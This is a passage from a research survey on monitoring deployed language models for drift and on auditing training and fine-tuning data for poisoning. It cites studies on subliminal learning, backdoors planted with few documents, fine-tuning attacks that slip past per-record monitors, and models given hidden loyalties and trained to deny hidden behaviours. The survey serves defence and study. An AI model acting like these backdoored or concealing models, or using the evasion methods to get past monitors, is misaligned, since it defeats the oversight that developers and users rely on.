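Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes such monitoring as a standard layer for deployed language models. Each interaction would produce a score for something like reliability, safety or agreement with the user's feedback, and a running test would trigger a review when the scores changed. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) runs a CUSUM on the accuracy of companies that serve open-weight models, to catch any whose quality drops after passing an initial check. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes tracking how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge.

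*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a sliding window on four safety classifiers. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with an equal number saved at the start. It measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, known as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. If 90% of the saved scores are below 0.1 but only 60% of the recent ones are, the gap is at least 0.3. In 87% of 800 trials, the monitor raised an alarm after the traffic changed and raised none on a comparison stream without a change. With the 100-score window, the alarm took 40 requests on average.

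That was an easy test, since the traffic switched completely from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. When only part of the traffic changed, the window of 100 needed a harmful share of 20% to detect the change in at least 80% of simulated streams. CUSUM needed only 4%, and detected the change after about 930 requests. The simulation favoured all the methods, because the scores came from a simple formula and each detector started exactly when the change did. But it still supports the theory that adding up weak evidence finds changes that a short window misses.

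The same approach can work within a single response. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies the theory to detecting when a language model starts to make things up. With a KL divergence of about 3.5 per token and one false alarm per 100 tokens, the shortest possible delay is ln(100)/3.5, or 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens and caught fewer than a third of the cases. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the detectors' score, which captured less than a quarter of the available information. A typical response in the data had about 120 tokens, so one false alarm per 100 tokens meant roughly one per response.

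Accumulating evidence isn't always better than checking each score alone. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors based on e-processes with a rule that raises an alarm when any score falls below a fixed threshold. On mathematics problems, the e-process monitors caught more wrong solutions, but the threshold caught them earlier, about halfway through the solution. The choice of score mattered more than the choice of test. With scores from the Streaming Content Monitor, the threshold caught nearly all harmful responses in the kind of data that monitor was trained for. With scores from Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, every method missed more than a fifth of the harmful conversations in another dataset.

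Settings may also not carry over from one model to another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed monitoring rules on GPT-4o-mini to detect declining performance in long dialogues, then applied them unchanged to two other models. CUSUM detected the decline in 6 of 18 dialogues with one model and in 1 of 18 with the other.

### Choosing the statistic in advance

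A provider that tracks only the overall flag rate will miss a shift in flagged requests from spam to weapons if the rate stays at 1%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model's behaviour changed only in particular respects, which a single overall score would have missed. To catch such changes, *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for moderating toxic text, uses five families of monitors, including one for attacks on people's identity and one for the risk of missing toxic content. Its general monitor detects changes in language but cannot show whether they matter for safety.

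A provider can run many monitors at once with little memory and a moderate increase in detection delay, though the hard part is deciding what to monitor. A thousand CUSUMs, each set to raise one false alarm per billion requests, would together raise no more than about one per million. Detecting a doubling from 1% to 2% would then take 5,300 requests instead of 3,500, and the monitors would need to store only a thousand numbers.

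Even if a provider had thought to count company names in a Count-Min sketch, it could not follow up the tip about Dunmore, because two mentions would be too few to distinguish from the sketch's error. Investigators still need the content of the requests after an alarm, as they did in the 2025 espionage campaign.

### Short and long windows

A longer window can detect smaller changes in the flag rate, but it takes longer to detect large ones. Suppose the normal rate is 1% and the monitor raises an alarm when the count in the window is five standard deviations above normal. A window of 1,000 requests normally contains 10 flags, with a standard deviation of about 3.1, so the alarm threshold is 26. If the rate doubles, the window will contain about 20 flags, and the monitor will usually miss the change. A window of 10,000 requests normally contains 100 flags and has a threshold of 150, which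 the count reaches about 5,000 requests after the rate doubles. But if the rate jumps to 10%, the monitor raises an alarm after about 175 requests with the short window and about 550 with the long one.

Leong found the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Windows of 100 scores detected a change after 40 requests and windows of 200 after 46, but the shorter windows produced slightly more false alarms. A provider can run several windows at once with little extra overhead. The window length that customers and regulators will accept depends on policy as well as statistics.

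Even a long window can miss a slow change if the monitor compares it only with the previous window. If the flag rate grows by 2% of its value every week, neighbouring weeks look similar, but after a year the rate has almost tripled. *MOSS* (2026), which monitors search and recommendation systems, addresses gradual decline by saving a short record of each run's mean score, median score and share of alerts. It compares each new run with baselines from two windows. The records take almost no space, so a company could keep them for years.

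### Baselines that learn from the stream

Normal traffic changes with the time of day, the news and the provider's own products, so many monitors keep updating their baseline for normal traffic. An attacker can exploit this by sending requests that are only slightly unusual, until the monitor accepts what it would once have flagged. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far this attack can shift the baseline of a simple detector. The detector represents each request as a point, averages *n* past points to find a centre, and flags any new point more than a fixed radius from the centre. Each point it accepts then moves the centre a little.

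The table gives their bounds on the displacement *D* of the centre, measured in radii, after *i* hostile points. The last column applies these bounds to a detector that starts with 1,000 points and an attacker who wants to move the centre by three radii.

| Conditions | Bound on *D* | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The detector averages all points since the start | ln(1 + *i*/*n*) | At least 19,000 points |
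| Fixed window, and the attacker sends every new point | *i*/*n* | 3,000 points |
| Fixed window, and the attacker sends a share ν of the points | ν/(1 − ν) on average | At least 75% of the traffic |

A detector that averages all past points is hard to shift, because each new point counts for less than the one before. The number of points an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance they want to shift it, but the detector is also slow to adapt to honest changes in the data. With a fixed window, the number of points needed grows only in proportion to the distance.

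Limiting the attacker's share of the traffic gives much stronger protection. An attacker who sends 5% of the traffic can move the centre by only 0.053 radii on average, no matter how long the attack lasts. This bound assumes that the detector keeps accepting all the honest traffic. But once the centre has moved, the detector may reject some honest points, which increases the attacker's share of the points it accepts. Kloft and Laskov therefore also consider a detector that returns to a safe state and stops learning for a while when its false positive rate exceeds a limit α. If the attacker's share of the traffic is ν, the bound is then (ν + α(1 − ν))/((1 − ν)(1 − α)). With α at 1% and ν at 5%, this is 0.063 radii, only slightly more than the original 0.053.

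A large provider can reasonably hope that no attacker sends more than 5% of its total traffic. That limit does not hold for a monitor that learns a separate baseline for each account, because an attacker who owns an account sends all of its requests. The table's second row applies to such a monitor.

The usual reply is to compare new traffic with a fixed reference set that an attacker cannot influence. Leong's monitor does this with the scores it saves at the start. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied a related design, in which a classifier keeps learning from the stream but a filter built from clean data decides which examples it may learn from. A strict enough filter prevents an attacker from reaching certain goals, however many examples they send, but a simple attack quickly gets past a filter that is too loose.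 The filters worked well when harmful and harmless examples were easy to tell apart, but less well on harder problems with many dimensions, as text usually has. A strict filter also rejects honest examples that the classifier should learn from.

A fixed reference set becomes outdated, however, and it may not represent normal traffic well even at the start. When Leong tested one classifier on a more varied mix of harmless prompts, including code and creative writing, the window monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Leong recommends calibrating the monitor on representative traffic. The reference set also has to be collected before the harm begins. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, the models' performance began to decline with the first turn of a dialogue, before a monitor could collect any reference data.

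If a provider replaces its reference set automatically, an attacker can shift the baseline again, only more slowly. Staff can check each new set by hand, but they may not notice a small shift. A better safeguard is to compare each new set with the oldest one as well as the previous one, since many small shifts in the same direction add up to a large difference. Leong's reference sets contained at most 500 scores each, so a provider could keep every set it had ever used with little storage.

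## The view that reading the data is not enough, whichever way it is read

The checks described so far all look for harm in the records themselves. Some researchers argue that this can fail for training data, however much of it an auditor reads. A set of records can change a model's behaviour even if a reader would find nothing harmful in any single record or in the whole set.

Most of the evidence concerns fine-tuning sets, which are much smaller than the sets used to train a model from scratch.

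### A preference passed on in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through unrelated data. For example, they instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's favourite.

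An auditor who read every list would see only numbers. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, with 10,000 lists per animal. Training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves raised the share of Qwen's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

One proposed explanation is that a model cannot make some tokens more probable without also affecting unrelated ones. When the student learns to imitate the teacher's numbers, its taste in animals also moves towards the teacher's. This would work best if both started as the same model, which was generally necessary in the original experiments. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) note in *Phantom Transfer* that the effect almost vanished when a Qwen student learned from numbers written by GPT-4o. An outsider would therefore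 need a teacher built on the model they want to influence. Accidents may be more likely, since a developer can easily train a model on text from another model with the same base.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The rank sets the size of this addition. Wolves appeared in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. Removing the standard instruction that had preceded every training example cut the rank-32 figure to 12.9%. Some animals and some models showed no effect.

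These results may not apply to commercial services. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service trains them. Subliminal learning shows that reading the data can fail, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

### What a check on single records cannot see

Some AI companies let customers upload examples and fine-tune a model on them. The company typically screens each example before training and then each exchange with the finished model. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue that these checks have a limit that better classifiers cannot remove.

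The argument assumes that the company allows some harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as a request to classify or translate it. It also assumes that the model's harmless answers vary in ways that recur from one question to the next. This ordinary variation can then carry a meaning that only the customer knows. The customer differs from an honest one in the pattern across exchanges. Each individual exchange is one that the original model might have had with an honest customer, so a check that flagged it would have to flag honest customers too.

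In Davies and colleagues' main experiment, a fine-tuned GPT-4o correctly answered 98.4% of 61 forbidden questions it had not seen in training. A monitor for policy violations blocked at most 1.6% of the exchanges. When the researchers added a monitor for anything suspicious, the model's score fell to 96.7% in one version of the attack and 82.0% in another. The same monitors blocked at least about two-thirds of the exchanges in older attacks that used codes, because coded text looks odd. The questions were all multiple-choice, and the researchers do not consider the attack the most practical one available.

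The argument covers only checks that judge records one at a time. Davies and colleagues leave open how well an auditor could do by examining many records together, though a small experiment suggests that an attacker can make the pattern harder to find. Even 1,000 records contain about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten, far too many to check, so the auditor needs some idea of what to look for.

Coded records can be easy to find when the auditor has enough information. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt both versions of the attack with harmless questions and gave a language model a full description of the hidden pattern. The model found all 1,035 coded records in each version and wrongly flagged none of the 1,035 clean ones. A real auditor would not have that description. The clean records were also ordinary multiple-choice questions, which are probably easier to tell from the coded ones than honest requests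 of the same kind would be.

### Cats in hats

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a planted pattern from a natural one, even by comparing all the records. Statisticians can find corrupted records if they know how clean ones are distributed, for example along a bell curve, but nobody has such a description for photographs.

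Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every label remained correct. Models trained on the pictures were more likely to predict "cat" when a picture contained a hat, so the hat worked as a trigger.

A dataset whose photographers simply liked putting hats on cats could be identical, file for file, to the poisoned one. A program that reads only the dataset must classify both the same way, so it gets one of them wrong. More memory, passes or computing power would not help.

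Some triggers arise without an attacker. Models trained on the ordinary ImageNet tend to answer "tennis ball" when someone adds a tennis ball to a picture of something else. Antlers similarly make models trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to answer "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

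Every detector therefore relies on some assumption, and each assumption can fail:

| What the detector assumes | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned records stand apart in a model's internal representations, as spectral signatures require | An attacker who knows the defence can make them blend in |
| The trigger has a certain size or shape | A natural-looking trigger such as a hat may not |
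| Poisoned records do not help the model with clean ones | Poisoned records with correct labels may help |
| Useful clean patterns appear in more records than an attacker can alter | Many useful patterns are rare |

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest pattern in the dataset. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average performance on examples with a given pattern when *k* training examples contain it. The pattern's strength is *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*), the gain from one more example. If a tenth picture with a red square raises the model's success on such pictures from 40% to 55%, the strength is 15 percentage points. Sky is a much weaker pattern, because one more picture containing it would change the model's performance very little.

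If the assumption is false, some natural pattern would make a better trigger than the planted one, and a defender would have no reason to worry about the planted one first. But measuring a pattern's strength takes a lot of computation. The researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 to illustrate the idea, though their practical detector uses an approximation.

### A guarantee with four conditions

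The Conformal Separability Test, the statistical test by Esfandiari and colleagues, avoids assumptions about what a trigger looks like or how strong it is. Its guarantee instead depends on four conditions:

- The auditor has reference data known to be clean.
- The clean records are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally probable.
- Each record has one of a finite set of labels.
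- The attack uses a trigger and works, so that a model trained on the poisoned data confidently gives the attacker's label where a clean model would not.

For each item, the test makes two lists of plausible labels, one based on the clean data and one on the suspect data. It measures how badly the item fits with each label, then calculates what share of the comparison records fit at least as badly. A label is plausible if this share is above a threshold ε. The test flags the item if the two lists have no label in common.

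Suppose an attacker has taught a model to label any aircraft with a small coloured square as an airliner. For a fighter jet with the square, the list of possible labels based on the clean data might contain only "fighter" and the list based on the poisoned data only "airliner", so the test flags the picture. If the two datasets are independent and both clean, each list contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε, so the lists share no label with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75% if ε is 5%.

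In practice, the test did better than this. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it missed 1.4% of the poisoned items and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the clean ones. It also detected 91% of cases in a subtler attack that spreads small changes over several pictures, although that attack succeeded only 35% of the time.

This is consistent with Khaddaj and colleagues' argument that an auditor needs outside information, because the clean reference data supply it. The test also requires trained models. All the experiments used images, so the results may not carry over to language models, whose free-form answers do not come from a short list of labels.

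### Eleven defences against one fine-tuning set

Draganov and colleagues tested whether defences that work on the data can stop a dataset designed to get past them. Its records look like ordinary short answers to ordinary requests, but models trained on them come to favour a chosen target, which in these tests was Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. Unlike subliminal learning, the effect also passed between unrelated models, though its strength was unpredictable. One Qwen model named Reagan in 96% of answers but Catholicism in only 12%.

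They tried eleven defences, including a control that removed a random tenth of the records. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target as its favourite after the control and after five of the other defences. Models trained on clean data almost never did.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth removed | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
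| Word frequencies compared with a clean version | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language model told how the attack works | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Every answer reworded by another model | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on poisoned records | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

The informed language model flagged less than 6% of the poisoned records. Rewording reduced the effect by more than half for three targets but did not remove it. The classifier stopped the attack only for Stalin, even though it was trained on real poisoned records for all four targets.

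These results are strong evidence that the judge and the rewording fail, but weaker evidence that spectral signatures and similar methods do. Every record in these tests was poisoned, so a method that looks for an unusual minority had no clean majority to compare it with. The researchers also took their representations from a general text model, whereas Tran and colleagues took theirs from a model trained on the suspect data. In a second version of the attack, where the favouritism appeared only after certain cues, half the records were clean. This version also survived the informed judge and the rewording, but the paper does not report results for the other methods.

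The effect depended on the share of poisoned records, not their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned records out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. This differs from the finding that about 250 documents can be enough, and it gives developers some protection, because an attacker who supplies a small part of a large mixture would probably have little effect. An attacker who supplies most of a fine-tuning set could still have a large effect.

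Draganov and colleagues did not formally test human reviewers. They also tried only to change a model's preferences, so they did not show that the same approach could plant a more complicated behaviour, such as sabotaging code.

### When the data reveal more than the model

In another experiment, reading the data worked better than questioning the trained model. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme acts that would help a particular politician, but only if the user already seemed inclined towards such acts. The main models did this in about 70% of suitable conversations and in at most 1% of conversations about another politician.

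The researchers also mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions. From each mix, they drew 100 conversations at random and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, rate how concerning each was from 1 to 5. The table covers the conversations rated 5.

| Poisoned share of the mix | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
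| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Two clean conversations received the top rating of 5 in every mix, so precision fell only because poisoned conversations became rarer. The paper doesn't report recall, but samples of this size would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations on average, so the monitor probably gave a 5 to somewhat less than half of them. These numbers are tiny, but a developer needs only one clear example to start an investigation.

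Black-box audits, in which the auditor can question the model but cannot see inside it, mostly failed. Lamerton and Roger tried five techniques, including asking direct questions and writing the start of the model's answer. None revealed the loyalty when the auditor did not know which politician to ask about, even if the auditor knew what kind of user triggered it. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best technique worked in 17% of attempts on the main models and 3% on the diluted ones.

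The monitor in this experiment judged each conversation separately, as an item filter would. It succeeded because the poisoned conversations openly encouraged violence, while the finished model showed this behaviour only in rare circumstances. In the main attack by Draganov and colleagues, by contrast, the records look harmless, but the model readily names its favourite when asked. Lamerton and Roger accept that an attacker could write data that their monitor would miss.

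### Recording where data came from

Researchers who doubt that reading is enough want developers to add other evidence. Draganov and colleagues recommend keeping records of where each training example came from, who or what wrote it, and who has changed it since. These provenance records could settle the case of the cats in hats if they showed that one supplier had altered the pictures. They would also let a developer limit any one supplier's share of a fine-tuning set, which should help against an attack that depends on that share.

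Draganov and colleagues did not measure how much provenance helps. Provenance has gaps, since an insider or someone with stolen credentials can add records under a trusted name. A page's recorded source, such as Wikipedia, may also be correct even though someone tampered with the page shortly before the developer copied it.

### Auditing the trained model

An audit can use the data to decide what to ask the model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an auditing language model access to a fine-tuning dataset and to the target model before and after training, and asked the auditor to rate the risk from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight harmful fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, auditing each 20 times. The harmful models were fine-tuned on data that had passed OpenAI's screening.

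| What the auditing agent could use | Caught with no false positives | Caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The same, plus a harm test it could adapt to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |

In one audit, the agent worked out a code it had noticed in the training data and used it to ask both the original and the fine-tuned model how to make a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned one gave a harmful answer in the same code. Neither the data nor a standard set of questions would have shown this so clearly. Reading everything was still useful, because a tool that summarised every part of the dataset helped the agent find an attack in which only 1% of the records were harmful. The agent caught subliminal learning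 less often than any other attack.

The false positive rates come from only 100 audits of harmless models, so 1% is a single false alarm. The errors also varied between audits of the same model. A second agent that reviewed ten audits before deciding, using only the data and the two models, caught 49.4% of the harmful cases with no false alarms.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested audits without the training data in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit to it. An auditing agent could chat with a model and then make ten guesses, one of which was right in 35.5% of runs. Success rose to 58.0% with the best extra tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue. These results somewhat overstate how well the audits work,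 because every model had a hidden behaviour and the agent could not raise a false alarm about a clean one.

Draganov and colleagues also audited the models trained on their poisoned data. When they asked direct questions, such as what the model's favourite thing was, a judge found something odd in every evaluation of the pro-Reagan model and in 30% of evaluations of a clean one. Direct questions worked much less well on the version that needed a cue. Petri, an automated auditing program that holds test conversations with a model, could hardly tell either version from the clean model.

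### Looking inside the model

Auditors with access to a model's internal numbers can look for signs of a behaviour that the model does not show in conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent several tools for this. On the models easiest to audit, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained most strongly against confessing, the agent did almost four percentage points worse with the tools than with chat alone.

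One reason is that agents often failed to use what the tools found. One tool sorts a model's internal activity into recognisable topics. In a model trained to oppose AI regulation, the topics included AI governance, and the agent found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat. But in a model trained to cheat on programming tests, the tool pointed towards competitive programming and the agent still asked only general questions about code.

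Comparing a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning may work better. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study in which an agent that did this identified the subject of the fine-tuning data much more accurately than agents that could only ask questions. But narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually clear traces, so a behaviour that develops gradually during ordinary training could be harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether tools that help auditors find implanted behaviours will help with natural ones.

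## How rare a harm can be before each method misses it

A check that recognises harmful records well may still fail because they are so rare. A small sample may contain none, and a scan of everything may flag so many harmless records that nobody gets to the harmful ones. This matters more the fewer records it takes to do harm.

### About 250 documents at every size

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a training set, such as 0.1%, which would make poisoning harder as training sets grew. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch.

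The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and their training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Half of the models got 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computing. The other 36, all of the two smaller sizes, got 10 or 40 tokens per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and trained three models for each combination of settings.

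The poisoned documents planted a simple backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. They compared the models' output on 300 prompts with and without the phrase, and counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size.

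The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the tokens in the smallest model's standard training set, a share more than twenty times as large, but the backdoor was no stronger. Its strength depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the amount of clean text around them.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they planted a switch from English to German. During fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the switch with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

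The researchers note that their largest model was small by commercial standards, that the planted behaviours were simple, and that they did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training. In a small experiment, further training almost eliminated the German backdoor in an open model and cut its success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But that training used German questions with English answers, which directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who didn't know about the backdoor might not include such examples.

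Anthropic, which took part in the study, argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must choose the documents before the developer inspects the data and the model.

### Harder behaviours need more documents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent runs a harmful command on the user's computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then put them through the usual later stages of training with clean data. They gave each model 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful on that prompt if any attempt contained the command.

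With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0% at all three model sizes. With 2,500, it was at most 0.1% in three runs and 1.4% in a fourth. These tests were each run only once, so the 1.4% may be partly noise. With about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the training set, the more effective version of the attack succeeded on 13% of prompts with the smallest model and 93% with the largest. The finding about 250 documents does not hold for this behaviour in models of up to 4 billion parameters, though larger models may need fewer documents.

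In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents in 161 runs with different numbers of clean and poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data, and successful backdoors became common from about 1,000. Close to that limit, the result depended on the run's random starting conditions. *ToxScreen* (2026), which tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, also found that success varied unevenly with the attacker's goal and model size.

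Some effects depend on the poisoned share of the training data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that a general loss of quality grows with that share. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. So 250 documents is a sensible bad case for planning a defence, but the figure does not hold for every harm.

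### Sampling and scanning 260 million documents

Suppose the 260 billion tokens of the largest training set come in documents of 1,000 tokens each. The set then contains 260 million documents, and 250 poisoned ones are about one in a million. If an auditor reads *k* documents at random, the chance that at least one is poisoned is

1 − (1 − 250/260,000,000)*ᵏ*.

A sample of 10,000 documents has about a 1% chance of containing at least one poisoned document, and a sample of a million has about a 62% chance. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3.1 million documents, or 1.2% of the set. If the auditor must see two poisoned documents to recognise the attack, a sample of a million has only about a 25% chance of being enough.

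A full scan covers all 250 harmful documents, but a filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% also flags about 260,000 harmless ones. Even if the filter catches all 250, only about one flag in 1,000 is correct. A reviewer who spent a minute on each flag would need about 4,300 hours, more than two working years.

Reading everything therefore does not remove the base-rate problem, which is that when harm is rare, false alarms outnumber real cases even if the filter seldom makes mistakes. The same filter applied to a random million documents would raise about 1,000 false flags and, on average, one true one. The full scan finds 260 times as many poisoned documents and also raises 260 times as many false alarms. Only a lower false positive rate improves the proportion:

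| False positive rate | False flags in 260 million documents | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 14 million | 0.002% |
| 0.1% | 260,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 2,600 | 9% |
| 0.0001% | 260 | 49% |

The 5.4% comes from *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for training data that combines several media, which caught 98.4% of poisoned examples on average. *GradSentry* (2026) reports that its filter for fine-tuning data caught every poisoned example in datasets where 1% to 90% of examples were poisoned. Even 1% is about ten thousand times the share in the worked example. The filter's recall might stay as high at lower shares, but its precision would fall steeply.

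Many studies don't publish the false positive rate needed for this calculation. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) surveyed 21 evaluations of defences against a related attack, in which someone plants documents in a library that a model consults while answering. Twelve of the evaluations didn't report the rate at the threshold the defence would use in practice.

A developer can apply two filters in a row and treat only the documents that both flag as suspect. If each filter has a false positive rate of 0.1% and their mistakes are independent, both will flag only about 260 of 260 million harmless documents. In practice the number would be higher, because the same odd documents tend to confuse both filters. Requiring both flags also lowers recall. If each filter independently catches 90% of the poisoned documents, both flag only 81%.

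Comparing the flagged documents with each other may help more. If the 250 poisoned documents share an unusual phrase, a full-dataset audit can find them as a group, while a random sample of a million documents would contain about one of them. Hu and colleagues varied the subjects and styles of their documents, but all of them had to teach the same command. A search for unusual strings that recur in unrelated documents might find that command, although ordinary web pages also repeat many strings.

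### Deleting flagged documents without reading them

The developer may be able to delete the flagged documents without reading them. In the example, this would remove 260,000 documents, only 0.1% of the data, so low precision does little harm and recall matters most. A filter with 60% recall would leave 100 of the 250 poisoned documents, and one with TraceGuard's recall would leave four. Souly and colleagues found that 100 were too few for a successful attack.

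An attacker can make up for these losses by planting more documents, so Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall. Their figures suggest that a filter must catch 99.5% of 500,000 poisoned documents to leave 2,500, and 99.95% to leave 250.

The quality filters developers already use are not a substitute for auditing. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planted comments on web pages and passed the extracted text through ordinary curation filters. About 5.5% of the pages with planted comments survived, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, so the filters mostly rejected pages for reasons unrelated to the poison. Removing duplicate documents made no difference.

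Deletion also has drawbacks that the 0.1% figure doesn't reflect. Because the false positives are not a random sample, a filter for harmful commands might remove much of the useful text about computer security. A developer who never looks at the flags also won't learn that somebody attempted an attack, or which sources to distrust.

### The memory needed to notice a repeat

To compare documents, a program has to store some information about them. The simplest comparison checks whether any record occurs twice. Sketches that track the most common items don't help, because they soon drop a record with only two copies. In the worst case, a program that reads the data *p* times needs memory on the order of *n*/*p* bits, where *n* is the number of different records that could occur.

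The proof turns the program into a conversation between two people. Alice and Bob each have a set of records, with no repeats within either set, and want to know whether any record is in both. Computer scientists call this problem set disjointness. Suppose some program can detect a repeat in one pass with *s* bits of memory:

1. Alice runs the program on her records.
2. She sends Bob the contents of its memory, a message of *s* bits.
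3. Bob loads them into his copy of the program and continues with his own records.
4. If the program reports a repeat, the two sets share a record. If not, they don't.

The program's memory therefore can't be smaller than the shortest message that lets Bob answer correctly. With *n* possible records, Alice could have any of 2ⁿ sets. For any two of these sets, some record is in one but not the other. If both sets produced the same message and Bob held only that record, he would give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one. Each set needs its own message, so the message must be able to take 2ⁿ values, which requires *n* bits. With three records, for example, there are eight possible sets, so Alice needs three bits.

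This short proof covers one pass by a program that never makes mistakes. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* cites a harder result, that Alice and Bob still need on the order of *n* bits even if they can send messages in both directions, make random choices and accept a small chance of error.

That result also covers repeated passes. After each pass except the last, Bob sends the memory back to Alice, who starts the next pass. As *Better Gap-Hamming Lower Bounds via Better Round Elimination* (2009) explains, *p* passes correspond to 2*p* − 1 messages. Together the messages must contain on the order of *n* bits, so the program's memory must hold on the order of *n*/*p* bits. *Space Complexity Dichotomies for Subgraph Finding Problems in the Streaming Model* (2026) uses the same argument with a fixed number of players. An auditor would have to read the data about ten times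 to cut the minimum memory by roughly a factor of ten.

### A Bloom filter in 325 megabytes

Memory that grows with the number of records can still be small. One bit for each of 260 million documents takes only 32.5 megabytes, and a Bloom filter needs a small multiple of that if the auditor accepts some false matches.

A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. For each document, several hash functions each pick a position in the row. If the bits at those positions are all 1 already, the program reports that it has probably seen the document before. Otherwise, it sets them to 1. Suppose there are two hash functions, document A gets positions 2 and 7, and document B gets 4 and 7. If A appears again, both of its bits are already 1, so the program correctly reports a repeat, as it does for every exact copy. But if a new document C gets positions 2 and 4, the program wrongly reports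 a repeat, because A and B have already set those bits.

With 10 bits per document, the filter for the example takes 2.6 billion bits, or 325 megabytes. With seven hash functions, the share of bits set to 1 after all the documents is about 1 − e^−0.7, or 50%. A new document then gives a false match if all seven of its bits happen to be 1, which has a probability of

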